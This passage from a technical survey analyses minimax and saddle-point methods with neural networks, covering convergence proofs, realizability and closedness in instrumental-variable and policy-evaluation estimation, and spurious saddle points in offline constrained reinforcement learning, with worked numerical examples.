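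The number of steps needed for accuracy ε is of order (K/μ)³·log(1/ε), times a factor polynomial in d and in the inverses of n and the widths. K and μ are now measured in the outputs. For the demand curve with λ = 0.01, the primal modulus is 0.02 and K is about 1, so the cubic factor alone is about 125,000. Weak penalties therefore make the number of steps in the guarantee large, although each further tenfold gain in accuracy adds only a fixed number.

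For n = 1,000 and d = 100, n³/d is 10 million neurons, ignoring the factor μ² and the constants. Each neuron has 100 input weights and at least one output weight, so each player would have about a billion weights, or a million per training example.

The required width depends heavily on the data. Before its last simplification, the proof has a width of order n·s⁶, where s is the largest singular value of the matrix of training inputs. (This omits μ² and a second measure of how varied the inputs are, which the proof takes to be about 1.) For well-spread inputs, s² is about n/d, so the width is of order n⁴/d³, which matches n³/d only if n is about d². With 1,000 examples of dimension 100, n⁴/d³ gives 1 million neurons, while n³/d gives 10 million. For arbitrary inputs of length 1, s² can be as large as n, which raises the width to n⁴, or a trillion neurons for the same 1,000 examples.

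The power of n is also less well supported than the general argument. To simplify the bound on the path, the appendix shrinks the primal player's step size but keeps the contraction factor c for the larger step. Smaller steps slow the contraction, so the path need not become shorter. Correcting this could change the required width, but a large enough width would still work, because widening the network increases R and shortens the path.

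In slides from a 2025 talk, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis compare their n³ width requirement with a result for ordinary minimisation that needs only n^1.5. They leave open whether games require wider networks or whether the difference comes from the proof.

The theorem covers only two-layer networks with twice differentiable activation functions, which excludes ReLU but allows smooth substitutes such as GELU and softplus. The proof also excludes odd functions such as tanh. Training must use exact gradients over the whole dataset.

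Strong convexity in the outputs is a more basic restriction. Without a penalty, the demand-curve objective is linear in f, so the theorem does not cover it. Adding a penalty provides the curvature but changes the solution, as before. The theorem does not cover GANs either, although Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis list them as hidden convex-concave games. That description treats the generator's choice as a probability density. The theorem requires an objective that depends on both networks' outputs at fixed inputs, but a GAN evaluates the discriminator at points that the generator can move.

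### Choosing inputs to fixed networks

The same paper also considers games in which the networks stay fixed and the players choose their inputs. Adversarial attacks have this form when, for example, an attacker looks for one perturbation that fools several classifiers and an opponent puts more weight on the classifiers that resist it. The objective is

L(x,y) = F(x)ᵀA·G(y) + (ε/2)‖F(x)‖² − (ε/2)‖G(y)‖²,

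where F and G are random two-layer networks and A is a payoff matrix. The players adjust x and y by alternating descent-ascent. The theorem states that if the random weights have small enough variances, the players reach an ε-approximate saddle point with high probability, in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε.

The proof again needs a lower bound on the smallest singular value of a Jacobian, this time with respect to the inputs. It multiplies the smallest singular values of the two weight matrices and of the diagonal matrix of activation slopes between them. This is not valid when the hidden layer is wider than both the input and the output, because the second matrix can cancel the output of the first. With one input and one output, the derivative of the network is a sum of m terms with random signs, so it is typically of order √m, but the lemma's lower bound is of order m. The theorem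 therefore needs a different bound. Smaller first-layer weights might repair the proof when there are at least as many inputs as outputs, since the network is then almost linear in its input.

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis tested the method on rock-paper-scissors. Each player controlled five numbers, which a fixed random network turned into a strategy for the three moves. In the run they plot, both players converged to playing each move a third of the time. The test was easy because they had centred the penalty on this known solution. The theorem and the experiment also concern random networks, while real attacks target trained ones.

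### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Width also replaces an assumed saddle point in inverse reinforcement learning, where the task is to infer an expert's reward function from recorded behaviour. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization*, look for the reward r whose optimal policy makes the recorded actions most likely. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and the optimal one here maximises reward plus entropy, a bonus for choosing randomly. They rewrite this likelihood problem as a game with the objective

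L(r,π) = E_expert[ Σ γᵗ·r(sₜ,aₜ) ] − E_π[ Σ γᵗ·(r(sₜ,aₜ) + H(π(·|sₜ))) ],

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at time t, γ is the discount factor and H is the entropy. The roles are reversed here, since the player who chooses the reward maximises and the player who chooses the policy minimises. The reward player wants the expert to earn more than any competing policy, and the policy player looks for the strongest competitor.

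For a fixed policy, L is linear in the reward r. The reward is a two-layer ReLU network with m neurons, and when m is large, the network is almost linear in its weights near its random initialization. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that L is concave in the reward weights up to an error of order m^(−1/2).

The saddle-point argument starts from any weights θ̃ where the gradient of the likelihood is zero. Let π̃ be the optimal policy for the corresponding reward. By definition, π̃ minimises L for that reward. The gradient of the likelihood at θ̃ equals the gradient of L in the reward weights with π̃ held fixed, so L's gradient is also zero. If L is concave in the weights, θ̃ therefore maximises L against π̃. The pair is then a saddle point, and θ̃ is a global maximum of the likelihood, whether or not the true reward lies in the network class.

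The convergence argument is weakest in its use of approximate concavity. The network averages its m neurons, so moving the weights a distance D changes the reward by at most D/√m. Within any fixed distance of the starting point, the error in concavity, of order m^(−1/2), is thus as large as the entire change in the reward. A meaningful change requires moving the weights by about √m, and over such distances the network need not be almost linear. The same scaling makes the slope of the likelihood small everywhere when m is large, so a small slope is poor evidence of an optimum.

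The paper's bound on the number of demonstrations has a similar problem because it falls with the square of the width. For m = 1,000, γ = 0.9, a likelihood error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.07 demonstrations. The bound also concerns the likelihood, not the distance to the true reward. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves L unchanged, so demonstrations alone cannot fully determine the reward.

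To train the system, Zhang and colleagues use a second network to estimate the future rewards that determine the policy. Both networks take one step per round, with step sizes chosen so that the policy keeps up with the changing reward. The convergence proof makes three further assumptions:

- Under every policy, the process forgets its starting state exponentially fast.
- The update that defines the optimal future rewards brings any two candidate estimates closer together.
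- The state-action pairs do not concentrate too heavily near any plane through the origin.

For wide networks, reaching error ε takes on the order of ε⁻⁸ steps, so halving the error takes 256 times as many steps. A version with an inner loop needs only about ε⁻⁴ reward updates, but the loop grows by one step each round, so the total number of steps is again of order ε⁻⁸. The paper leaves a full analysis of finite width to future work.

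In experiments on four simulated robots, with one expert demonstration for each, the one-loop method scored highest among the learning methods on three. On Half-Cheetah it scored 5,075, and the expert scored 5,098. The reward network had two hidden layers of 64 units, and a different algorithm, soft actor-critic, trained the policy. The results support the practical method but do not test the theorem's claims about very wide two-layer networks.

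## Realizability and closedness in estimating functional equations

Suppose training does find the exact saddle point of the sample game, which the convergence theorems promise only under demanding conditions. The resulting f can still be far from the true function, because the data are noisy and the dual player can expose only the errors that its class can express. Most of the statistical theory concerns two problems. In instrumental-variable regression, which includes the demand-curve problem, f must satisfy

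E[ Y − f(X) | Z ] = 0,

where Z is the instrument (the weather, in that example). In the evaluation of a fixed policy, f must satisfy

E[ r + γf(s′) − f(s) | s ] = 0.

### Noise inside the square

As in the demand-curve problem, minimising the squared observed errors gives the wrong answer, even with infinite data. In a small example, every episode starts in the same state, moves to a good or a bad state with equal probability, and then ends with a reward of 2 from the good state or 0 from the bad one. Without discounting, the true values are 1 for the start, 2 for the good state and 0 for the bad one. With these values, the error is always 1 at the first step and 0 at the second, so the squared errors add up to 1 per episode. With the incorrect values 1, 1.5 and 0.5, the error is ½ at both steps, so the squared errors add up to only ½.

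Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, compare squaring the error from a single sampled next state with ordinary regression, where squaring is harmless because the noise is the same for every candidate. Here the noise is smaller for candidates that give all the possible next states similar values. In 1995, Leemon Baird proposed drawing two independent next states from the same s and multiplying the two errors, since the average of the product is the square of the mean error. A simulator can supply the second draw, but recorded data usually can't, which is known as the double-sampling problem.

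A dual function g(s) removes the bias because it cannot depend on which next state occurred. With the true values, the errors of +1 and −1 at the start cancel for any g, so the dual player's best score is 0. With the wrong values, the mean errors are +½ in the good state and −½ in the bad one, and the dual player's best score is ⅛ per episode.

Another remedy that Jiang and Xie describe keeps the squared error but subtracts the loss of the best regression prediction q of the target T = r + γf(s′). This is the same game in different notation. With g = q − f,

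(f − T)² − (q − T)² = 2·[ g·(T − f) − g²/2 ].

### Errors that a small test class misses

Suppose the instrument Z takes two values, rain and sun, equally often, and a wrong demand curve has a mean error of +1 in rain and −1 in sun. If the dual player can choose only constants, g = c, the errors cancel and the objective is −c²/2. Its maximum is 0, so the wrong curve scores the same as the true one. If the dual player can choose any function of Z, the best reply is +1 in rain and −1 in sun, and the wrong curve scores ½.

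*Source-Condition Analysis of Kernel Adversarial Estimators* (Olivas-Martinez and Rotnitzky, 2025) shows that when a test class is closed under addition and scaling, a candidate's score is half the mean square of the test function closest to the candidate's mean error. In the example, the closest constant is 0, so the score is 0.

Choosing the smallest function that passes the test does not help. Suppose the weather fully determines the price, and the true f (measured from its average) is +1 at the rainy price and −1 at the sunny price. Constant test functions require only that f averages 0. The smallest such function is f = 0, which is the wrong curve in the example.

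Closedness rules this out, because the dual class then contains the mean error of every candidate.

Dikkala, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Estimation of Conditional Moment Models*, prove a result that relaxes closedness. They drop the term −g²/2 and let the test functions be building blocks. If the candidate's mean error, rescaled to have mean square 1, is a combination of test functions with coefficients whose absolute values add up to at most κ, then

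root mean square of the mean error ≤ κ · (largest average of g × error over the class).

Suppose there is one test function for rain, (1, 0), and one for sun, (0, 1). The mean error, (+1, −1), is the first minus the second, so κ = 2. The average product of the error and each test function is ½ in absolute value, and 2 × ½ = 1, which is the correct size of the error. Dikkala and colleagues use this approach for linear models with few relevant variables. In a simulation with 400 observations and one relevant variable, the mean squared error was 0.023 with 10,000 candidate variables and 0.050 with a million.

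### Bellman completeness

In policy evaluation, the mean error of f at s is (Bf)(s) − f(s), where

(Bf)(s) = E[ r + γf(s′) | s ]

is the value that f implies for s by looking one step ahead. Many methods use a single class F for both the candidates and the regression predictions q. Closedness then becomes Bellman completeness: for every f in F, the function Bf must also be in F.

Enlarging F can break completeness, as it can break closedness in general. Suppose a task has three states, A → B → C → end, and no rewards, so the true value function is zero. The class containing only the zero function is complete. If we add a function that is 1 at C and 0 elsewhere, completeness requires a function that is γ at B, which in turn requires one that is γ² at A. Jiang and Xie describe a general repair that adds the missing functions in this way. If the true environment is on a limited list, one can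 keep adding one-step-ahead functions for every environment on the list, for about as many rounds as the task has steps.

Without completeness, realizability can be surprisingly weak. Fitted evaluation starts from some f, regresses r + γf(s′) on s to get a new f, and repeats. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that this can diverge with infinite data, exact regression and a one-parameter class that contains the truth. Two states are enough to see it. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, there are no rewards, and F contains the functions with f(1) = c and f(2) = 2c. The truth is c = 0. Both regression targets are 2γc, and least squares with equal data from the two states gives

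new c = 1.2·γ·c.

At γ = 0.95, c grows by 14% each round. F is not complete because the targets are equal in the two states, while every nonzero function in F has twice the value in state 2 as in state 1.

The minimax method does better on the same class, but not for every γ. The dual player's test functions are the multiples of (1, 2), and the average product of (1, 2) with the mean errors is (3γ − 2.5)·c. At γ = 0.95 this is zero only for c = 0, so the method finds the true solution even though completeness fails. At γ = 5/6 it is zero for every c, so every candidate passes the test.

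Some environments guarantee completeness. If the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in known features of the state and action, Bf is linear in those features for every f, so the linear functions form a complete class.

### Distance, projected error and source conditions

An estimate can nearly satisfy the equation and still be far from the true function. Suppose, as before, that averaging over X given Z shrinks the i-th component of a function by a factor sᵢ. Where sᵢ is 0.01, an error of 1 in f changes the mean errors by only 0.01. Theorems therefore bound one of two quantities, or both:

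distance = √E[ (f̂ − f*)² ],

projected error = √E[ (E[f̂ − f* | Z])² ].

The projected error is never larger than the distance between the estimate and the solution. The problem is ill-posed if the projected error can be tiny while this distance is not. When the equation has several solutions, each has zero projected error, so a bound on the projected error does not determine which solution the estimate approaches.

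A source condition limits how much of f* lies in the components about which Z carries little information. With exponent β, it requires the i-th component of f* to equal sᵢ^β·cᵢ, where the squares of the cᵢ have a finite sum. For β = 1, this is the condition under which the game of Bennett and colleagues has a saddle point. In the earlier example with sᵢ = 1/i, the function with components 1/i² satisfies the condition for every β below 1.5, while the one with components 1/i satisfies it only for β below 0.5.

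The table compares four analyses for fairly simple classes and β = 1, ignoring logarithmic factors. Dikkala and colleagues study the half-square game, with the term −g²/2. Liao and colleagues add a penalty on f that vanishes as the data grow. Bennett and colleagues use the game in which g is a multiplier on the equation, and Olivas-Martinez and Rotnitzky use kernel classes.

| Game | Dual class must contain | Other main conditions | Error |
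|---|---|---|---|
| Half-square | every candidate's mean error | F contains a solution | projected, n^(−1/2) |
| Half-square, vanishing penalty | every candidate's mean error | F contains all lightly penalised solutions; unique solution; source condition | distance, n^(−1/6) |
| Multiplier | one correct multiplier | F contains the smallest solution; source condition | distance, n^(−1/4) |
| Half-square, Gaussian kernels | the mean error of every candidate of bounded norm | F contains a solution; stricter source condition | projected, n^(−1/2); distance, n^(−1/4) |

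Halving an error of order n^(−1/2) takes four times as much data. At n^(−1/4) it takes 16 times as much, and at n^(−1/6) 64 times.

### What closedness buys

The main theorem of Dikkala and colleagues measures the richness of the classes by a critical radius δ, roughly the size below which n observations cannot separate a real pattern from noise. It is of order n^(−1/2) for simple classes and n^(−1/4) in the worst case for kernel classes. Let f̃ be the best candidate in F. With suitable penalties, the projected error is at most a constant times

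δ + η + ε,

where ε is the projected error of f̃, and η is the largest distance from the dual class to any of the functions E[f − f̃ | Z]. This form requires δ to be at least ε. Otherwise the bound also contains ε²/δ, so penalties tuned for a very large sample make the guarantee worse if the class is badly misspecified.

The misspecification ε counts only after averaging, so a class can lack features that Z barely reveals at little cost. Converting the bound into a distance brings the cost back. Take sᵢ = 1/i, let f* have components 1/i², and let F and the dual class contain only the first k components. Undoing the averaging multiplies an error by up to k. Ignoring constants, with δ of order √(k/n), the distance is

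k^(−3/2) + k·√(k/n).

The first term is misspecification and the second is magnified noise. With a million observations, their sum is about 0.10 for k = 5, 0.06 for k = 10 and 0.26 for k = 40. If sᵢ instead fell like exp(−i), the factor multiplying the noise at k = 10 would be 22,000 instead of 10. This factor is infinite if two members of F differ by a function whose average given Z is zero.

For neural networks, Dikkala and colleagues assume that a dual network can approximate the average output of any primal network given Z. In their simulations with a handwritten digit as the instrument, their network estimator had a mean squared error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 for an earlier adversarial method. When the instrument and X were both images, the errors were 0.21 and 0.26, a difference within the margin of error. The theorem bounds the mean squared error only under further assumptions about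 the instrument.

### What a source condition buys instead

Bennett and colleagues do not assume closedness, and their rate follows from the curvature of the penalty f²/2. Let Δ be the largest difference between the sample and true objectives over both classes. By the same argument as for approximate saddle points, the estimate is within 2√Δ of f*. For simple classes, Δ is of order n^(−1/2), so the error is at most of order n^(−1/4).

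Convergence is slower for richer classes. If both classes consist of functions of d variables with α derivatives, the rate is still n^(−1/4) when α is above d/2, but it is n^(−α/(2d)) when α is below d/2. With ten variables and two derivatives, halving the error takes about a thousand times as much data. Bennett and colleagues leave open whether these rates are the best possible.

They also argue that a stronger instrument makes source conditions easier to satisfy but closedness harder. Suppose Z equals X in one observation out of a thousand and is unrelated to X in the rest. Averaging a function of X given Z then keeps its constant part and shrinks the rest by a factor of 1,000. All mean errors are nearly constant, so a dual class of constants is nearly closed, but the multiplier has to be about 1,000 times as large as the varying part of f*. If Z always equals X, the multiplier is f*, but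 closedness requires the dual class to contain the difference between f* and every candidate. Methods that rely on both conditions therefore need an instrument of intermediate strength.

The large multiplier also magnifies misspecification. If A and B are bounds on the sizes of f and g, and ε_f and ε_g are the distances from the two classes to their targets, the squared distance from the estimate to f* is at most

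(2A + B)·ε_f + A·ε_g + sampling error.

With A = B = 1 and ε_f = 0.0001, the first term adds less than 0.02 to the distance, but if B is 1,000 instead, it can add more than 0.3. Unlike in the half-square bound, ε_f is an ordinary distance here, so the full size of a missing feature counts toward it even if Z carries little information about that feature.

### Kernel classes

A kernel class contains sums of copies of a fixed bump centred at different points, and its norm is larger for rougher functions. If both players use such classes and are penalized on this norm, the game has a closed-form solution, so no training is needed. Olivas-Martinez and Rotnitzky prove that the distance is of order δ^(β/(1+β)) for β up to 1, with no further gain above 1. For Gaussian bumps, δ is about √(log n / n), so the rate slows from n^(−1/4) at β = 1 to n^(−1/6) at β = ½, up to logarithms. Their β refers to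 averaging and kernel smoothing combined, so the same value requires a smoother f* than in Bennett and colleagues' theorem.

The proof still needs closedness for candidates of bounded norm. Olivas-Martinez and Rotnitzky call this the "most conceptually opaque and difficult to justify" of the assumptions in such analyses, and leave open whether one can relax it.

A related kernel method avoids closedness by capping the norm of g instead of penalizing g². With a suitable kernel, every mean error then raises the score, but rapidly varying errors raise it only slightly, so the method in effect solves a more ill-posed equation. "Saddle points and realizability assumptions in minimax learning with neural networks" gives n^(−β/(2+2β)), for β up to 2, as the order of the best known bound on the estimate's distance from the solution, where β refers to an even stronger smoothing.

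The projected error matters in its own right when f is used only to estimate a single number, such as the average effect of a treatment. The usual estimators of such numbers combine f with a second estimated function, and their remaining bias is at most the projected error of one function times the distance of the other. With rates of n^(−1/2) and n^(−1/4), the product is of order n^(−3/4), well below the unavoidable sampling noise of order n^(−1/2). For the method with a capped norm, the theorems bound only the distance. At β = 1 for both functions, the product of the two distances is of order n^(−1/2), which is too large to ignore.

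### From a value function to the value of a policy

Policy evaluation also usually aims at one number, the expected total reward from the start. If a different policy collected the data, f has to take the action as an input too, so from here on s stands for a state and action together, and s′ includes the action that the evaluated policy would choose. Jiang and Xie use an exact identity:

estimated value − true value = (1/(1 − γ)) · average of f(s) − (Bf)(s),

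where the average runs over the situations that the evaluated policy itself would visit, with later visits discounted. The data come from other visits. Let C be the largest ratio between the two visiting frequencies. The root mean square of the mean errors over the policy's visits is then at most √C times what it is over the data. If F is complete and contains the true value function, the error in the policy's value is of order

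(V/(1 − γ))·√(C·log|F| / n),

where V is the largest possible total reward and |F| is the number of candidates.

This is a large improvement on methods that use no value function and reweight whole trajectories. Suppose there is one state with two actions, the data come from choosing between them uniformly at random, and the evaluated policy always takes the first. Only about one 20-step trajectory in a million matches the policy, so the few matching trajectories get very large weights, while the ratio C is only 2.

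If completeness fails by η, meaning that some Bf lies at a root-mean-square distance η from the dual class, mean errors of that size can go undetected in the game. By the identity, these can cause an error of up to √C·η/(1 − γ) in the policy's value, which is 200η when C = 4 and γ = 0.99. Long horizons and poor coverage magnify misspecification much as a weak instrument does, but the factor here is finite whenever C is, whereas an instrument's sᵢ can shrink towards zero.

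### Density ratios in place of completeness

The identity also shows that completeness asks for more than the policy's value requires. Let w(s) be the policy's visiting frequency at s divided by that of the data. Then

E[ w(s)·(r + γf(s′) − f(s)) ] = (1 − γ)·(true value − estimated value),

with the average taken over the data. A single test function, w, is enough to detect any error in the policy's value.

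One version of the density-ratio methods that build on this drops the term −g²/2. It averages the product of f's Bellman error and each test function, and picks the f whose largest average is smallest in absolute value. If F contains the true value function, that function makes all the averages zero, so with infinite data the chosen f must do the same. If the dual class also contains w, the chosen f gives the policy's exact value. This result assumes realizability of both the value function and w instead of completeness.

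In the earlier two-state example with γ = 5/6, every c passed the test. If episodes start in state 1, the policy's discounted visits are 1/6 to state 1 and 5/6 to state 2, while the data are split evenly, so their ratio w is (1/3, 5/3). The average product of w with the errors is −c/6, so only c = 0 passes. But the guarantee covers only the value of the starting state. If F contains all functions on the two states and w is the only test function, every f with f(1) = 0 passes, even if f(2) = 1,000.

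With finite data, the same argument gives an error of at most 2Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ is again the largest sampling deviation over the two classes. For simple classes whose test functions are no larger than w, Δ is of order V·√(C/n), so the rate and the dependence on coverage match those under completeness. Misspecification of the candidate class adds at most √C·ε/(1 − γ) to the error if the best candidate has mean errors of size ε. If the closest test function is ε_w away from w, this adds at most ε_w/(1 − γ) times the size of the chosen f's mean errors, so an inaccurate ratio adds little error when those mean errors are small.

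The two classes can also swap roles. The ratio satisfies an equation of its own: for every function f,

E[ w(s)·(f(s) − γf(s′)) ] = (1 − γ)·(average of f at the start).

A primal player can look for a ŵ that satisfies this equation for all f in a test class, and then estimate the policy's value as E[ŵ(s)·r]/(1 − γ). If the test class contains the true value function f*, then E[ŵ(s)·r] = E[ŵ(s)·(f*(s) − γf*(s′))], and applying the equation to f = f* shows that the estimate is exact even if ŵ differs from w. Because w is specific to one policy, searching for the best policy requires more than a single correct ratio.

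## Spurious saddle points in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning searches for a good policy using only a fixed record of past decisions. Jiang and Xie give clinical trials, online education and recommendation systems as typical uses, because nobody has an accurate simulator of patients, students or customers, and experimenting on real ones can harm them. A single correct density ratio is enough to evaluate a given policy, but to find the best policy, the learner must work with ratios and value functions for policies it does not yet know.

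The data are informative about a policy only if they cover the situations the policy would reach. As before, let C be the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a state-action pair and how often the data contain it. Many older guarantees hold only if C is moderate for every candidate policy, which can be impossible. In a decision tree with two actions and 20 steps, each of the 2²⁰ paths ends at its own leaf, so for any dataset some policy has a C of about a million or more.

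A weaker requirement is that the data cover one good policy, ideally the optimal one. A rarely tried action can then look good by chance. If one treatment has 10,000 recorded patients and another has two, the second may appear better only because both of its patients happened to recover. Pessimistic methods therefore rank policies by a lower confidence bound on their reward, but reliable bounds are hard to compute for neural networks. Another approach uses linear programming and limits how far the chosen policy can depart from the data.

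### A linear program and its Lagrangian

The occupancy measure of a policy, μ(s,a), is the share of time that the policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted:

μ(s,a) = (1 − γ)·Σ γᵗ·P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

If J(π) is the expected discounted reward of policy π, then (1 − γ)J(π) is the sum of μ(s,a)·r(s,a), which is linear in μ. A nonnegative μ is the occupancy of some policy exactly when it satisfies a flow equation at every state s:

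Σ over a of μ(s,a) = (1 − γ)·d₀(s) + γ·Σ over s′,a′ of P(s | s′,a′)·μ(s′,a′),

where d₀ is the distribution of the starting state. The left side is the time spent in s, and the right side is the time that flows into it. Finding the best policy therefore means maximising a linear function under linear constraints. The policy that produces μ takes each action in proportion to μ(s,a).

Now give the constraint at each state a multiplier V(s), and write μ as a ratio w times the frequencies in the data. With a single starting state s₀, the Lagrangian becomes

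L(w,V) = (1 − γ)·V(s₀) + E[ w(s,a)·(r + γV(s′) − V(s)) ],

where E is an average over the data. The usual roles are reversed here, because the primal player chooses w and maximises, while the dual player chooses V and minimises.

Suppose both players can choose any function. If the bracket has a positive average for some state and action in the data, the primal player can raise w there and increase L without limit. The dual player must therefore choose V so that V(s) is at least the reward plus the discounted next value for every action. When the data cover every state and action, the smallest such V is the optimal value function V*. V* and w*, the ratio of an optimal policy, form a saddle point.

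This suggests choosing a ratio class that contains w* and a value class that contains V*, and using data that cover the optimal policy. The pair (w*, V*) is then still a saddle point of the restricted game, because restricting the classes preserves any saddle point they still contain. However, L is linear in w, so other pairs may be saddle points too.

### A saddle point with a worthless policy

Ko and colleagues give an example with five states and γ = ½. Going left from the start leads to a safe state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. Going right leads to a fork, where left leads to a rich state that gives a reward of 2 at every step forever, and right leads to an empty state that never gives any reward.

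The optimal values are 2 in the safe state, 4 in the rich state, 0 in the empty state, 2 at the fork and 1 at the start. Both actions at the start are optimal, as long as the agent goes left at the fork.

In their version of the game, the primal player chooses an occupancy μ and, separately, a policy π. The dual player chooses a function Q(s,a), an estimate of the value of taking action a in state s:

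L(μ,π,Q) = (1 − γ)·Q(s₀,π) + Σ μ(s,a)·( r(s,a) + γ·E[Q(s′,π)] − Q(s,a) ).

Here Q(s,π) is the average of Q(s,a) over the actions that π takes in s. The occupancy class contains only μ*, the occupancy of the policy that always goes left, which spends half its discounted time at the start and half in the safe state. The policy class contains that policy and a bad one, which goes right at both the start and the fork. The value class contains the optimal value function Q*. (The original example also has a constraint that every policy satisfies, and its value class includes multiples of Q*. Neither changes the outcome.)

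Both policies have the same payoff against Q*. Q* assigns a value of 1 to both actions at the start, so the first term is ½. The brackets are zero at the two state-action pairs that μ* visits, and μ* never visits the fork, so the policy's choice there has no effect. The dual player has no better reply than Q*, so the bad policy belongs to a saddle point with value ½, even though following it leads to the empty state and no reward.

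The error comes from Q*, which assigns going right at the start the value it would have if the agent then chose well at the fork. The value class contains no function that gives the values when the agent chooses badly there.

The example does not depend on the exact tie at the start. If we drop the redundant constraint and the multiples of Q*, and set the safe state's reward to 1.01, the bad policy no longer belongs to a saddle point, but the primal player could gain only 0.005 by leaving it. The bad policy's true loss is 0.505 on the same scale. With a small dataset, sampling error could easily hide such a small gain.

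The same problem arises when the primal player chooses only a ratio, as in an example by Zhan and colleagues. In the five-state problem, one candidate occupancy spends half its time going right at the start and half in the safe state. No policy can do this, since going right does not lead to the safe state. The candidate violates the flow equation by ¼ at the fork and by −¼ in the safe state. Because V* assigns a value of 2 to both states, the violations cancel in the Lagrangian, and the candidate gets the same payoff as the true optimum, even with infinite data. The resulting policy goes right and reaches the fork, where the candidate does not specify an action.

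### A value function for every policy

Ko and colleagues remove these false saddle points with a stronger realizability condition. The value class must contain Q^π, the true value function of π, for every policy π in the policy class. The ratio class still only needs to contain w*.

In the five-state problem, the value function of the bad policy assigns 0 to going right at the start. If the dual player switches from Q* to this value function, the payoff falls from ½ to 0, so the bad policy no longer belongs to a saddle point.

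The general proof uses two identities. For the true occupancy μ^π of a policy, the flow equation cancels every term that contains Q, so L(μ^π, π, Q) = (1 − γ)J(π) for every Q. For the true value function Q^π, every bracket is zero, so L(μ, π, Q^π) = (1 − γ)J(π) for every μ. Let (μ̂, π̂, Q̂) be any saddle point of the restricted game. Then

(1 − γ)J(π*) = L(μ*, π*, Q̂) ≤ L(μ̂, π̂, Q̂) ≤ L(μ̂, π̂, Q^π̂) = (1 − γ)J(π̂).

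The first inequality holds because the primal player cannot gain by switching to the optimal pair, and the second because the dual player cannot gain by switching to Q^π̂. So π̂ is at least as good as π*. The learned occupancy μ̂ may still be wrong, but the policy does not depend on it. If the players' possible gains sum to at most ξ instead of zero, (1 − γ)J(π̂) is at most ξ below the optimum.

When the problem has constraints, the dual player also chooses a multiplier for each constraint. If some policy satisfies every constraint with a margin of at least φ, the optimal multipliers sum to at most 1/φ. Ko and colleagues let the dual player's multipliers sum to as much as B = 1 + 1/φ. For each policy and each constrained reward, the value class must also contain the policy's value function for the main reward plus B times that constrained reward. The dual player can then put weight B on the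 worst violation, which makes the penalty larger than anything the policy could have gained by violating the constraints.

The condition is demanding, but enlarging the value class cannot violate it, though doing so can violate Bellman completeness. Adding policies to the policy class can violate the condition, because the value class must also contain each new policy's value function. If the true environment is on a known list, one can construct a suitable value class by computing the value function of every policy in every environment on the list. This class would be large, but the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of its size. For neural networks without such a list, the condition is an assumption that nobody can check from the data alone. Ko and colleagues leave open whether a weaker condition would suffice for iterative methods.

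### Learning the policy directly

The separate policy in this game also avoids the need to derive a policy from the ratio w(s,a). That derivation requires multiplying w(s,a) by the data's frequency of each action in s, which is often unknown. A common substitute is weighted imitation, which chooses the policy that maximises the average of w(s,a)·log π(a|s) over the data.

Ko and colleagues construct a case where this substitute fails with probability at least ¼, however large the dataset. The case has two states, only one of which has rewards, and two candidate policies, a good one that earns ½ and a bad one that earns 1/14. The good policy imitates the learned ratio better in the state with rewards, and the bad policy imitates it better in the other state, where the choice of action does not matter. These two advantages almost balance, so sampling noise determines which policy is selected.

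The PDOCRL algorithm updates the ratio and the policy over many rounds. It can update the ratio with projected gradient steps, and it updates the policy by shifting probability towards actions with high estimated values. In each round, the dual player chooses the value function and multipliers that minimise the current objective. The algorithm returns a policy chosen at random from these rounds.

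The theorem assumes that these updates have no regret, meaning that over many rounds each does about as well on average as the best fixed choice. It also assumes a routine that finds the dual player's best value function. Gradient steps on the ratio satisfy the first assumption if the ratio class is convex, which network classes usually are not. Under these assumptions, and with a known bound C on the ratios, the error in the reward and in each constraint is of order

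C·√(log(|W|·|Π|·|Q|) / n),

where |W|, |Π| and |Q| are the sizes of the three classes. This leaves out logarithmic factors in the failure probability and the number of constraints, and factors that depend on the discount and the margin φ. The amount of data needed for error ε is therefore of order ε⁻². In the version without constraints, the learned policy also competes with any other policy in the class whose ratio is in W, so the data need not cover the optimal one.

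Ko and colleagues tested PDOCRL on eight simulated robot tasks with safety limits, from a benchmark called BulletGym. They normalised the costs so that 1 is the limit. The averages for PDOCRL and five of the seven methods they compared it with are:

| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| PDOCRL | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| CPQ | 0.33 | 1.12 |
| BC-Safe | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| COptiDICE | 0.55 | 2.55 |
| CDT | 0.68 | 1.04 |
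| BCQ-Lag | 0.74 | 3.11 |

PDOCRL was the only method that stayed within the cost limit on every task, but it had the lowest average reward of the eight methods. On the two tasks with a four-legged "ant" robot, both its reward and its cost were close to zero, so it apparently stayed safe by achieving very little. BC-Safe, a form of imitation learning, stayed within the limit on average and earned considerably more reward.

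A version of PDOCRL that extracts the policy from the ratio did much worse, with an average reward of −0.22 and a cost of 1.96. This supports learning the policy directly, although the version that extracts it got a higher reward on three of the eight tasks. The experiments do not test whether the networks met the realizability condition.

### What a penalty on the ratio changes

Zhan and colleagues had removed the false saddle points in 2022 with a different method, PRO-RL. It subtracts a penalty α·E[f(w)] from the Lagrangian, where f is strongly convex, for example f(w) = w²/2. This makes the objective strictly concave in w, so every saddle point of the restricted game has the correct ratio for the penalised problem.

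The five-state problem shows where the correction comes from. Suppose the data contain three state-action pairs equally often: going left at the start, going right at the start, and being in the safe state. The data never contain the fork. The true optimal occupancy and the impossible candidate both have a ratio of 1.5 on two of these pairs and 0 on the third, so the penalty is the same for both and cannot directly distinguish between them.

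However, the penalty changes the value function that the dual class must contain. At the penalised saddle point, the bracket equals αw wherever w is positive and is at most zero wherever w is zero. For α = 0.1, the safe state therefore has value 1.7 and the start has value 0.7. The fork's value can be at most 1.4, so the violations no longer cancel. The impossible candidate then scores at least 0.075 less than the true optimum.

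A dual class that contains only V* therefore no longer satisfies the realizability assumption.

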